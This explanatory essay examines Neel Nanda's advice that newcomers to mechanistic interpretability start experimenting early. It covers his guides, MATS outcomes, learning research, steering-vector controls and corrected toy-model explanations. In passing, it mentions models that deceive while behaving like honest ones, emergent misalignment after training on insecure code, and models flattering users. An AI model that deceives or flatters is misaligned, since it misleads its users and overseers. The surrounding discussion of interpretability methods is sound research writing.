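# Neel Nanda's "just start" advice for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability

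## What Nanda advised in 2023 and the argument behind it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal numbers and computations produce its outputs. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has told newcomers to the field since about the start of 2023 to run experiments on neural networks early instead of reading at length first. His two main reasons are that a newcomer needs little to begin and that the experiments return results quickly. "Just start" paraphrases this advice. His closest phrases are "Just do stuff", from his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2023), and "you can just get started now", from an interview later that year, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*.

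### The field and one of its findings

Training adjusts a neural network's millions or billions of numbers until its outputs are good. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, and training leaves no explanation of why the outputs are good. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* (2023), Nanda compares the researcher's task to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs. In practice, the researcher loads a model, inspects its activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing an input), changes some of them and watches what happens to the output.

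In February 2023 Nanda told AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, that the core of the field was understanding a single trained network, even if that took a lot of time and effort. This approach rests on a bet that there is something inside the network to understand. As Nanda described the bet to The Inside View, a network learns algorithms, and the ones its architecture expresses most naturally make sense to people. He thought most machine learning researchers would call the project doomed.

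Induction heads are one of his favourite examples of a finding. A language model predicts the next word of a text. "Nanda" is normally an unlikely word after "Neel", since few people have that name. But if "Neel Nanda" appeared earlier in the same text, "Nanda" becomes a very good guess, and models do predict it. They also predict repetitions in randomly generated text, which is very unlike their training data, so memorised phrases can't explain the ability.

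The mechanism takes two steps because an attention head, which carries information from one position in a text to another, compares the current word with each earlier word separately. It can't directly detect which earlier words were next to each other. So a first head adds to each word a record of the word before it, and "Nanda" now carries the record "preceded by Neel". When "Neel" appears again, a second head in a later layer matches it to that record and raises the model's estimate that "Nanda" comes next.

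Nanda and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first found this in two-layer toy models, then in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Nanda later saw it in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion. This matters for his advice because it is his best evidence that an experiment on a tiny model can reveal something true of a large one. But it is a favourable case. Nanda warned in the 2023 talk that real induction heads are messier than the two-step account. On AXRP he counted only three well-understood circuits (groups of components that together carry out an algorithm) in real language models, and wanted at least twenty.

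### Nanda's position and the two podcast episodes

Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and nearly went into finance. Instead he did several research internships and then joined Anthropic, where he worked with Chris Olah, who led what was then a tiny subfield. By February 2023 he had left Anthropic and was working independently, writing teaching material for the field. He was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team. He now runs the company's mechanistic interpretability team, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 interview with him for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

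Nanda's role in the field and the field's small size in 2023 both affect how to read his advice. He had built much of what a newcomer would use, including TransformerLens, a code library for looking inside language models, a long glossary and a set of video walkthroughs. The field was easy to enter, as he described it, in part because of this work. He was also open about his enthusiasm, which the quickstart guide labels "extremely biased". Later in 2023 he estimated that the field had 30 to 50 people, and he recalled thinking at the outset that he could be among its top researchers within a year. In 2025 Wiblin spoke of hundreds of contributors.

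The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, released two podcast conversations between Nanda and its host Gus Docker that February. The first, *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks* (2023), came out on 9 February and is mostly general, covering how Nanda chose to work on AI safety, what a safety researcher does all day, how far neural networks resemble brains, and how he formed independent opinions about AI. The second, *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), followed a week later and is about the field itself. Docker and Nanda spend close to an hour discussing its successes, its promise, whether it makes AI safer and whether it is moving fast enough. The advice to newcomers comes in the closing segment, "How can you help with mechanistic interpretability?", which starts at 57:44.

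The Institute has not published a transcript of either episode, but Nanda gave the same advice in writing and in transcribed conversations at about the same time. Those texts contain his exact wording and reasoning.

### The argument in steps

Nanda never laid the advice out as a formal argument. Assembled from his texts of the period, it runs as follows:

1. A newcomer needs little in order to begin.
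2. Experiments give results within minutes.
3. People learn research skill mainly by doing research.
4. So a newcomer should begin experiments early and let them guide the reading.

In his quickstart guide for a weekend hackathon, Nanda says it is enough to play in a free online notebook with a smallish model that someone else has trained, copying code from an existing demonstration. He writes that the bar for entry "can be much lower than other areas of alignment", alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, but adds in the next paragraph that it is "still far from zero". Nanda and Smith had made a related point in their 2022 guide to the prerequisites, where they wrote that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". That claim is compatible with there being real prerequisites.

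Experiments in mechanistic interpretability are fast because they usually use a model that somebody else has already trained. In most of machine learning, a researcher has to train a model to find anything out, which can take hours or days. In one experiment from the 2023 talk, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the researcher wants to know where in the network the knowledge about the landmark is stored. The researcher runs both sentences, copies the activations of a single layer from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris". If it does, that layer carries the relevant information at that point in the sentence. If nothing changes, the researcher tries another layer. The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so the comparison controls for everything else, such as the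 grammar and the need for a city. On a small model each attempt is quick, which is what Nanda means by forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and getting "feedback within minutes".

Nanda makes his fullest case for learning research by doing it in the introduction to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), a list of projects that he graded by difficulty for people new to the field. He writes that much of the skill is practical and intuitive, and that people build it best by playing with models and trying to understand them. Even the concepts that a learner should get from papers, he adds, make more sense to someone who already has those intuitions. He gave another reason when he explained to The Inside View why he posts recordings of himself at work. Papers are the polished end product, he said, and a newcomer who reads them does not see how anyone got there.

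The argument depends mostly on this third premise. Easy entry and quick results show that newcomers can run experiments early and with little effort, but not that an hour of experimenting teaches more than an hour of reading. If most research skill came from books, a newcomer could accept everything Nanda says about free notebooks and fast experiments and still sensibly read for six months. Nanda bases the premise on his own experience and on watching people enter the field, and he does not compare learners who started early with learners who read first.

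Nanda argues that experiments should guide the reading because a concrete question gives learning a direction and exposes the knowledge a person lacks. Someone trying to find out how a small model adds five-digit numbers, one of the problems on his list, soon discovers which parts of the model's architecture they do not understand and can read about those. Nanda also doubts that reading and research are separate activities in this field. In his getting-started guide, the longer text behind the quickstart, he argues that because results come so fast, a person who wants to engage deeply with a paper should be running the model it studied and testing its basic claims.

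The four steps concern when a person who has already decided to learn mechanistic interpretability should start experimenting. They become career advice only if the field is worth entering, a premise Nanda often leaves unstated when he gives the advice. He argues for it elsewhere, mainly on the ground that a deceptive model and an honest one could behave identically, so only a look inside would tell them apart. But he sometimes relies on the field's practical attractions instead. In the 2023 talk he asks why he works in mechanistic interpretability and whether his listeners should, and answers that it is really fun, getting started is easy and the feedback is fast. Those are good reasons to start soon, but much weaker reasons to choose this field over another.

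### How strong the advice is

Nanda's own texts are milder than the slogan, which suggests that beginners should put the papers away. In the getting-started guide, he says learners should spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing around with the insides of models. A person with thirty hours a week could follow this rule and still read for twenty of them.

Nanda first published the guide on 25 December 2022, seven weeks before the second episode, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the index of posts on his website. He revised it afterwards. The current text mentions LLaMA 7B, which Meta released only in late February 2023, so the rule of a third may be a later addition. But he already took the same attitude in his quickstart guide of 31 January 2023, where he tells readers to watch one video, skim a code demonstration, find a problem they like and jump in, and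 to consult the longer explanations whenever they get stuck.

The getting-started guide offers three ways to continue after the fundamentals, one of which is reading around the field. Nanda wants people who choose reading to code as well, and he prefers that they understand a few papers deeply rather than skim many. For people with no strong preference, he recommends choosing one exciting paper, studying it closely and reproducing its results. He describes going straight to an open problem as less gentle, and suitable as a first step only for people who are actively excited by it. His own trainees at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, also prepared first, spending much of their first month working through this guide.

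Nanda rejects a long period of reading before any practice. He told the audience of the 2023 talk not to assume that they needed to spend two months or more reading papers first. In the introduction to the open problems, he describes two mistaken attitudes that he keeps meeting. Some people believe they must master many skills before they try research. Others expect research to be easy and conclude, the first time they get stuck, that they are not cut out for it. The advice to start early is meant for the first group. He tells the second group that the bar for getting started is not that high, but that good research is a difficult skill, which is especially hard to learn without a mentor and which PhD programmes take several years to teach. He therefore tells beginners to count a failed project as a success if they learned from it. Starting, in his sense, means learning by experiment, with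 no promise of a useful result.

He also did not think that everyone who started should stay. In the AXRP interview, he described the researcher as an unusual mixture of a mathematician handling a formal object, a natural scientist investigating a confusing organism, and a programmer. He predicted that "a bunch of people" would be bad fits for this, while others would suit it and be bad fits for other parts of alignment, and said that it was worth checking. In the same interview, he called it completely plausible that the whole field was doomed.

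Nanda told the audience of his 2023 talk that about 20 hours would give a person meaningful information on whether they enjoyed the work. He pointed to the task he set applicants to his MATS stream, 10 to 20 hours of attempted research, which some 70 people had completed. This may be the best reason for an undecided person to experiment early, since a trial of that length makes sense even for someone who isn't convinced the field is worth entering. But enjoying those 20 hours is little evidence that the work matters or that the person will become good at it.

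## How much a newcomer needs before the first experiment

Nanda's claim that the field is easy to enter holds for running a first experiment, but less well for producing a result that other researchers can use, and least well for getting a paid research job. His guides mostly describe how to reach the first experiment, while the success stories that make the field look open are about people who went on to write papers.

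### The first experiment

The most detailed list of requirements is an early one, Nanda and Smith's *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*. It lists linear algebra, basic probability, enough calculus to follow the chain rule, Python, and PyTorch, a code library for building neural networks. The linear algebra is conceptual. For instance, learners should understand that a matrix is a map between vector spaces and that the same vector has different coordinates in a different basis. The coding tests are small, such as running a linear regression in a free online notebook. The largest task is to write a working copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from a template with automatic tests. In their view, anyone who manages this basically understands the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

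Nanda's getting-started guide from the same period adds TransformerLens to what a newcomer should learn. He thinks learners are ready to move on from the library's tutorials once they understand about 80% of the solutions.

In September 2025 Nanda published an updated guide with three stages. The first covers the basics and lasts at most a month of full-time work, about 200 hours, so a person with ten hours a week would need up to five months. He assumes that the reader already knows basic Python and introductory machine learning, so a complete beginner would need longer. He tells people with a head start to move on sooner, and warns everyone not to expect to feel "done".

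| | Guides of 2022–23 | Guide of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the basics | No fixed limit | At most about 200 hours |
| Main coding exercise | GPT-2 from scratch | A simple transformer from scratch |
| Library | TransformerLens | TransformerLens, or nnsight for larger models |
| Computer | Free notebook, or a plan at about $8 a month | Free notebook at first, then a rented graphics processor |
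| Models to study | GPT-2 and others up to about 7 billion parameters | GPT-2 for exercises, the Qwen3 family for research |
| Help from AI | ChatGPT or Copilot for plotting code | Tutor, literature search and coding aid throughout |

The 2025 guide is also more specific about methods. Nanda names four techniques that a learner should be able to explain and to code on a small model, with as much help as they like:

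- Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept off the activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many parts, which people can often interpret. Learners only need to use one that somebody else has trained.
- Maximum activating examples are the texts to which a given part of the network responds most strongly.

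One exercise in the guide takes little code and still leaves a beginner plenty to get wrong. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 Small, and records the activations at a middle layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a steering vector, a direction that pushes the model's behaviour a chosen way:

*v* = mean(happy activations) − mean(sad activations)

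While GPT-2 writes replies to new prompts, the learner adds *αv* to its activations, where *α* controls how much of *v* to add. A second language model then rates how happy the replies sound, and the ratings should go up. In footnotes, Nanda warns that the first token (word or word fragment) of a prompt has abnormal activations, so learners should leave it out of the averages. He also warns that the effect varies a lot with *α*, so they should try several values. Neither fact follows from linear algebra or PyTorch. A beginner who knows neither fact could write correct code, see no effect and wrongly conclude that the idea fails.

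Experiments like this need little computing power because GPT-2 Small has only about 124 million parameters. It fits easily on a free notebook, though Nanda calls such notebooks "very constraining to use long-term". In 2026, interpretability researchers were working on open models such as Qwen3.6-27B. Its 27 billion parameters take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than a free notebook's graphics processor can hold. The nnsight library partly gets around this limit because its developers host some large models and let outsiders inspect them remotely.

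### AI tools as tutors and coders

Nanda argued in 2025 that language models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, which makes them useful to newcomers to a field. He suggests giving a model a paper or a library's source code and asking questions about it, having the model set exercises, and explaining each new idea back to the model for criticism. Because models tend to flatter users, he recommends telling the model that the explanation is someone else's and that this person wants brutal honesty.

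Nanda advises people working through tutorials to use a language model only as a tutor and never paste in its code, because the point is to learn. For research, he thinks it is a mistake not to make language models a core part of coding. Even then, he preferred an editor that makes the AI's code easy to read over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which he found "tempting but bad for learning and iteration". He also recommends rewriting key experiments by hand before publishing, in case the model introduced a bug.

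Nanda's evidence is his impression that his MATS scholars of six months earlier were much better than those of a year earlier, and he credited a good part of the difference to better language models. Successive cohorts also differ in who applies and whom he picks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tools. He expected his advice about the tools to go out of date quickly, and AI companies have since released successors to the models he named.

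The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *You and Your Research Agent* that all its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily, after building their own infrastructure and practising a lot. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied individual neurons in models with downloadable weights, and in some cases had a Claude agent choose which neurons to examine. Their approach needs no labelled examples and no training of a sparse autoencoder, so it avoids some of the preparation that other methods require.

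All this makes experiments easier to write, but it helps less with judging whether their results mean anything. Because everyone can now write experiments more easily, a working one is weaker evidence of its author's skill than it was in 2023.

### A result that others can use

Nanda's MATS stream provides the best record of beginners getting from a first experiment to a paper. His call for applicants in summer 2025 asked them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice. They could study for as long as they liked beforehand. About 32 people would enter a paid five-week online phase, which ended with two full-time weeks of research in pairs. About 8 of them would continue to 12 weeks of research in Berkeley, based largely on that project. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the same number of places in each phase for the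 following round.

In one 2025 cohort, five of Nanda's eight scholars started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. Halfway through the programme, some of them had already helped explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Almost all scholars in his recent cohorts have published at least one conference paper as joint first author.

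These results show that a newcomer can do publishable work within months. It's unclear from them how often an unselected beginner working alone would succeed, but there are several reasons to expect a much lower rate.

People new to interpretability may still have plenty of other technical experience. Nanda lists the backgrounds of 33 scholars from his four most recent cohorts. Thirteen were postgraduates or postdocs in machine learning, and five were former software engineers. Seven were undergraduates, so a long career is not required, but most of the group had technical training well beyond the list of prerequisites.

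The scholars had also passed two rounds of selection based on research much like the work they went on to do. Nanda chose the 8 after watching the 32 do research for two weeks. He doesn't report how many inexperienced people attempted the 12-hour task and made no progress, and without that number nobody can estimate a beginner's chances from the five successes out of eight.

Each pair also had a 90-minute check-in with Nanda every week, and scholars received a stipend and help with housing, so they could work full time. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, by a fellow who worked with other mentors in early 2026, reports that most fellows in the wider programme put in 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and several more at weekends. A beginner with a job and no mentor has none of this. *The Field at a Glance* (2026), a newcomer's notes that draw heavily on Nanda's writing, calls the field accessible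 but warns of "traps that can waste hundreds of hours".

Nanda says that he also helped 8 to 10 people outside the final eight turn their two-week projects into papers. These people had passed the first selection and taken part in the same cohort's online phase, but did not get a place in Berkeley.

Selection is also far from precise. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data, counts about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for summer 2026. In three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A companion analysis, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, looks at 23 of Nanda's trainees who also went through the general MATS screen. Of the 9 who passed it, 5 were ranked by at least one mentor, as were 8 of the 14 who failed it, an almost identical proportion. The sample is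 very small, and some of those rankings may have come from Nanda. Still, the result fits his statement that he looks for people who show promise in research rather than those who look best on paper. It also means that rejection by a general screen is weak evidence about a beginner's ability to do this work.

The money available for research has grown as well. MATS offered each fellow $12,000 of computing over 12 weeks for summer 2026, and $8,000 a month for the ten-week autumn programme. Its call for winter 2027 gave a limit of $16,000 a month on technical tracks, or about $48,000 if the programme counts as three months. (The application page gives $24,000, which matches three months at the lower rate for non-technical tracks.) These sums are budgets, not records of spending, and they cover other kinds of AI safety research too, but they are far more than the $8 a month for the notebook plan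 that Nanda once suggested. People can still do useful work on small models, but an independent researcher who wants to study large ones now competes with people who have thousands of dollars a month to spend.

### A paid job

Nanda says his curriculum does not prepare people for most industry jobs. He designed it to get them started on independent research, and he thinks it is often good enough for academic labs. Most industry labs require significantly stronger engineering skills, because researchers there work in a large, complex codebase with hundreds of colleagues. He says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his own team doesn't hire seemingly promising researchers. He has no great advice on acquiring the skill, beyond working in bigger codebases and programming with more experienced people. The free notebook that makes a first experiment easy gives no practice in this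 kind of engineering. In 2025 Nanda also expected deep engineering skill to be much harder to automate than shallow skill.

Some training programmes test for these skills before admitting anyone. The winter 2027 application to MATS included a 20-minute reasoning test, and applicants who got far enough in its empirical track also took a coding assessment of three to five hours. Such tests may be better at screening people out than at finding good researchers. Across three cohorts, *MATS fellow selection* found that scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. This may be partly because most of those admitted had scored well, so their scores varied little.

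Formal experience matters less. In its winter call, MATS welcomed technical researchers who had never worked in machine learning if they could show strong reasoning and research potential. But some mentors want people who can already work fast. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now works for him at Google DeepMind, runs a separate stream. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, he says he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch.

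By summer 2025 Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers, and he counted seven former scholars doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. Two more led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni, across all subjects, now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. That is encouraging for someone who has won a place in the program, but it is weak evidence about the chances of someone who has just finished the tutorials.

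### Reading before experiments

In the 2025 guide, Nanda repeats his warning against months of reading, which he calls a common mistake among "academic types". He still says learners should skim widely with a language model's help, and should read at least one paper carefully and in full, summarise it, and work out what problem it was meant to solve.

One objection is that people who read too little repeat existing work. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made this complaint about the field as a whole in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), arguing that interpretability researchers in the AI safety community kept reinventing or renaming ideas from elsewhere. One of his examples was superposition, the packing of many concepts into the same parts of a network, which overlaps with older work on "entangled" representations. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and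 Sarah Wiegreffe trace how the mechanistic interpretability community formed separately from natural language processing researchers who were already studying the insides of language models.

Nanda accepts much of this objection. He lists accidental repetition among the common mistakes in mechanistic interpretability and says there is now little excuse for it, since language models can search the literature. He tells people moving on to serious projects to "Check first!" He doesn't ask the same of their first exercises, since he still recommends reproducing a known result as a way to learn. The objection therefore applies mostly to papers presented as new work, rather than to first experiments.

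His reply works less well against Casper's version of the complaint. If two communities use different words for the same idea, a beginner who has learned only one vocabulary may not know what to search for. A language model can help, because it can match descriptions as well as keywords, but the beginner still has to recognise an old idea under its other name. Reading more papers in the field would not fix the problem either, because the missing work is mostly outside it.

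Nanda also advises against reading everything first because the literature can mislead newcomers. He often sees them take up research directions that the field has moved on from, because those are the papers they found while catching up. He now counts work on small models trained on arithmetic and similar tasks among these directions, although his 2022 list of open problems recommended such projects. He also warns that many papers are misleading or false, and suspects that at least one of his own recent papers is.

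When a reader asked Nanda how long to spend choosing between areas of AI safety, he recommended a weekend project to find out whether the work suits them. He made one clear exception, for the question of how a field is supposed to reduce risk. He conceded that trying things helps much less with that, and that reading the key recent papers in each area is valuable.

Education researchers have long argued over whether students should try problems before or after being taught the method. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur's *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried a problem first did better on average than those who were taught first, by 0.36 standard deviations. That difference puts the average student in the problem-first group ahead of about 64% of the instruction-first group. For children in roughly the second to fifth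 years of school, the results favored instruction first.

Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006) that novices learn poorly when teachers leave them to work things out. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once, and a novice who is searching for a solution has little capacity left for learning from it. Worked examples free some of that capacity, but they help less as learners gain knowledge, until guidance stops helping.

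The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because the students in Sinha and Kapur's favoured condition also got instruction, but after trying the problem. Neither paper supports leaving a beginner alone with a hard problem indefinitely. Nanda's 2025 sequence, which starts with tutorials and supplied solutions and moves on to open-ended projects, fits the advice of Kirschner and his colleagues fairly well. His 2023 suggestion to watch one video and jump in is closer to trying the problem first, but someone working alone has to find the later instruction themselves. Neither paper covers people learning interpretability or compares early experiments with months of private reading, which is the choice Nanda's advice is about.

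## What fast feedback teaches and where it misleads

A beginner can learn fairly reliably from a quick experiment whether the code runs and whether the model's output changed, but much less reliably why it changed. The happiness steering vector exercise in Nanda's 2025 guide is small enough to illustrate both points.

### The happiness vector, step by step

The steering vector *v* is the average activation on the happy prompts minus the average on the sad ones. Each of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers outputs an activation, a list of 768 numbers, for every token. The learner picks a middle layer, such as the sixth, and averages its activations over the tokens in each prompt, then over the prompts in each set. Whatever the two sets share, such as ordinary English grammar, mostly cancels in the subtraction, so *v* points from the typical sad activation to the typical happy one. While the model generates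 a reply, the learner replaces each activation *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the steering, and the remaining layers compute the output from the changed activations.

Nanda excludes the first token because it acts as an "attention sink". Attention heads always have to attend to something, and when no earlier word is useful they tend to attend to the first token, whose activations are often far larger than the rest. Suppose they are 30 times as long as an ordinary activation, and that the happy prompts have 8 tokens each and the sad ones 12. The first token then makes up an eighth of the happy average and a twelfth of the sad one. The difference is 1/24, so *v* would contain a stray component 30/24, or 1.25, times as long as an ordinary activation. That component would come from the difference in prompt length, not mood.

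The learner tries several values of *α* because *v* has no natural unit. If *α* is too small, the text barely changes. If it is too large, the activations no longer resemble anything the model produced in training, and the text tends to become repetitive. A sensible search might cover 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, plus a few negative values, which should make the replies sadder.

Suppose the language model that rates the replies now gives them 7 out of 10 for happiness, up from 4. The learner changed only one thing, so the experiment shows that adding this vector at this layer causes the text to read as happier. It does not show that the model uses the direction to represent happiness. If the happy prompts were about weddings and the sad ones about funerals, *v* may capture the difference between those topics instead. Adding a vector can also change the output even if its direction plays no part in the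 model's normal processing.

A few controls would narrow down the explanation:

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A random vector as long as *v*, with the same search over *α* | Any push of that size has this effect |
| A check that the steered text stays coherent | The score rose because the text became a string of cheerful words |
| Happy and sad prompts on the same topics | *v* stands for subject matter |
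| A cheerful opening sentence and no steering | An ordinary prompt works just as well |

Nanda's guide gives a case where comparing against a random vector mattered. The developers of RMU, a method for making a model forget chosen knowledge, thought the method relied on a meaningful steering vector. Later researchers found that it worked by adding a vector so large that it broke the model, and that a random vector did equally well.

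Comparing the steering vector with a plain prompt tests whether the method is useful. Nanda says that people who want others to adopt a steering vector need to show that it works better than changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives. GPT-2 Small was never trained to follow instructions, so the nearest equivalent is a cheerful opening sentence. A vector that works less well than that sentence could still reveal something about the model's internals.

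### Fast skills and slow skills

Nanda sorts research skills by how long people wait to find out whether they did well:

| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to give up; spotting a bad idea before spending a project on it |
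| Months | Having good research ideas, the core of research taste |

Nanda tells beginners to learn the skills with fast feedback first because they will get far more practice at them. Someone who sees a result every ten minutes gets about 240 in a forty-hour week, while someone who has to finish a three-month project to learn whether an idea was good finds out only four times a year.

Lawrence Chan, another interpretability researcher, makes a similar argument in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* (2023). Chan thinks newcomers probably have bad ideas because they don't yet know the main results and because much of the field's knowledge is unwritten. Testing an idea early shows them where their understanding is wrong. Writing code doesn't count as touching reality unless it gives the researcher concrete feedback on the idea. By that standard, getting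 a steering script to run without errors is only preparation, and the researcher first gets feedback by comparing the steering vector with a random one.

Chan also warns in the post against the opposite mistake, a reluctance to form any detailed picture of how a phenomenon works. Chan associates this mistake with academic and industry researchers, and associates too little contact with reality with people on the AI safety forums. So the argument supports running experiments early, but not relying on experiments alone. In December 2024, Chan thought the post had held up relatively well but would no longer actively recommend it, partly because the AI safety community had changed its habits.

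Nanda's guide sets a timetable for learning the skills in order. After at most a month on the basics, the learner spends two to four weeks on mini-projects, throwaway exercises of one to five days each. Choosing good problems is slow to learn, so he tells beginners to "cheat" by borrowing one, for example by reproducing a paper's main result and extending it slightly. While exploring, they should aim for a new plot every few minutes. If they have learned nothing in two hours, they should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. They end each project by reviewing what worked and what didn't for at least an hour.

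In the next stage, the learner works in sprints of one to two weeks and also starts to practise choosing problems and writing up results. After each sprint, the learner reviews it and moves on to something else unless the project looks truly promising. This limits the time lost to a badly chosen project, which a beginner's first choice probably is. But it also means the learner continues the projects with exciting early results, and Nanda himself regards excitement as a warning sign.

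A mentor can shorten the wait for feedback on the slow skills by judging in a minute an idea that would take months to test. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda compares a mentor's judgements to "supervised data", the labelled examples a machine learning model learns from. To collect this data, he suggests that students write down questions before a meeting and predict the mentor's answers. He also suggests that they score a list of research ideas out of ten before seeing the mentor's scores, then ask about the biggest disagreements.

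A mentor's verdict is still only a forecast, and a mentor with poor judgement will pass that judgement on. Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers. For people without a mentor, he suggests reading only the introduction of a paper, then predicting its methods and results. The exercise is free, but it trains people to predict what gets published, including results that later turn out to be wrong. He also recommends emailing less famous first authors with a small request, such as a chat about their work.

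### One small network, three explanations

The main objection to relying on fast feedback is that an experiment can finish in minutes, but it can take years to learn whether its interpretation is right, and sometimes we never do. Nanda partly concedes this in his own classification, where he lists a slow skill under the fast skill of interpreting a single experiment. The slow skill is spotting subtle illusions, where the results do not support the claim. One of his own papers shows how long this can take.

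There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing one rearrangement and then another always amounts to a third, and a small neural network can learn to name it. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer on tasks of this kind and asked how they did it. (Chan is the author of the post on touching reality.) Their answer was that the network turns each rearrangement *a* into a matrix *ρ(a)*, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and scores every possible answer *c* by

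score(*c*) = tr(*ρ(a)* *ρ(b)* *ρ(c⁻¹)*)

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. When *c* is the correct answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

They drew evidence from the network's outputs, its weights, its internal activations, and experiments that deleted parts of it. In the main network, scores from just two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. Keeping only that part of the output cut the network's error by 70%. A beginner who got numbers like these would have good reason to think the work was finished.

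Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. Instead, almost every neuron sorted the rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that put object 5 in position 1. A neuron of this type helps rule out one object in one position, and the 25 combinations of object and position are enough to identify any answer.

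Stander and colleagues also explained why the first account had looked so good. The number of cosets that a candidate answer shares with the correct one rises and falls with the matrix score, so both theories predict much the same outputs. To tell the theories apart, the team tried changes to the network whose effects their own theory could explain. Each neuron normally outputs zero when its input is negative. Making it output the absolute value instead cut the average error across 128 networks from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, a drop that the matrix theory gives no reason to expect.

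A second correction came in October 2024, when *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argued that both earlier accounts described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed: the network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices only permute them. This explains why the neurons show both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. They also repeated the earlier intervention experiments on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and got similar results. So although the experiments could have ruled out a false theory, passing them was only weak evidence that a theory was true.

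Wu and colleagues therefore set a harder test. A good explanation should let a program prove a minimum accuracy for the network faster than by trying every input. They trained 100 networks on the five-object task. Using their explanation, the program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in an average of 0.75 seconds per network. It never proved an accuracy above zero using the coset explanation, though they accept that this may partly reflect how pessimistically they translated that explanation into a program. They claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined.

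The network has 14,400 possible inputs, and checking all of them took 2.2 seconds on average. Explaining the answers took three research teams 20 months, and the explanation is still incomplete. The networks are far simpler than any language model, and the mathematics of the task was known in advance. Each correction came from new people who reanalysed the same kind of network. Chughtai and Nanda, who co-wrote the first paper, were open to correction. Chughtai discussed the project with the second team, and Nanda told the team to "not hold back for fear of offending" him. Wu's team did part of its work at MATS, so relative newcomers can make corrections of this quality, at least with support.

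### Findings in a network that has learned nothing

The universality papers disagree about a network that had learned its task, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that standard methods can also produce findings from a network that has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They got this result because they ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran.

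For the AI version, the researchers took BERT, an older language model from Google, and randomized all its weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and found the main directions in which those averages varied at every layer. Then they tested whether each direction correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, and a simple probe trained on the activations predicted the sentiment better than chance.

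The correlations mostly result from running many tests. At that threshold, about five in every hundred tests on pure noise will pass, and the researchers do not expect these to survive a standard correction. The probe, by contrast, succeeds because even a random network carries information about which words went in, and the probe itself can learn that "awful" signals a bad review. Its success shows that the sentiment can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network computed it.

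*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends guarding against this by running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and comparing the results. This need not take much compute. If the real network beats all of 20 random versions, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5%. In the researchers' tests on probes, the comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

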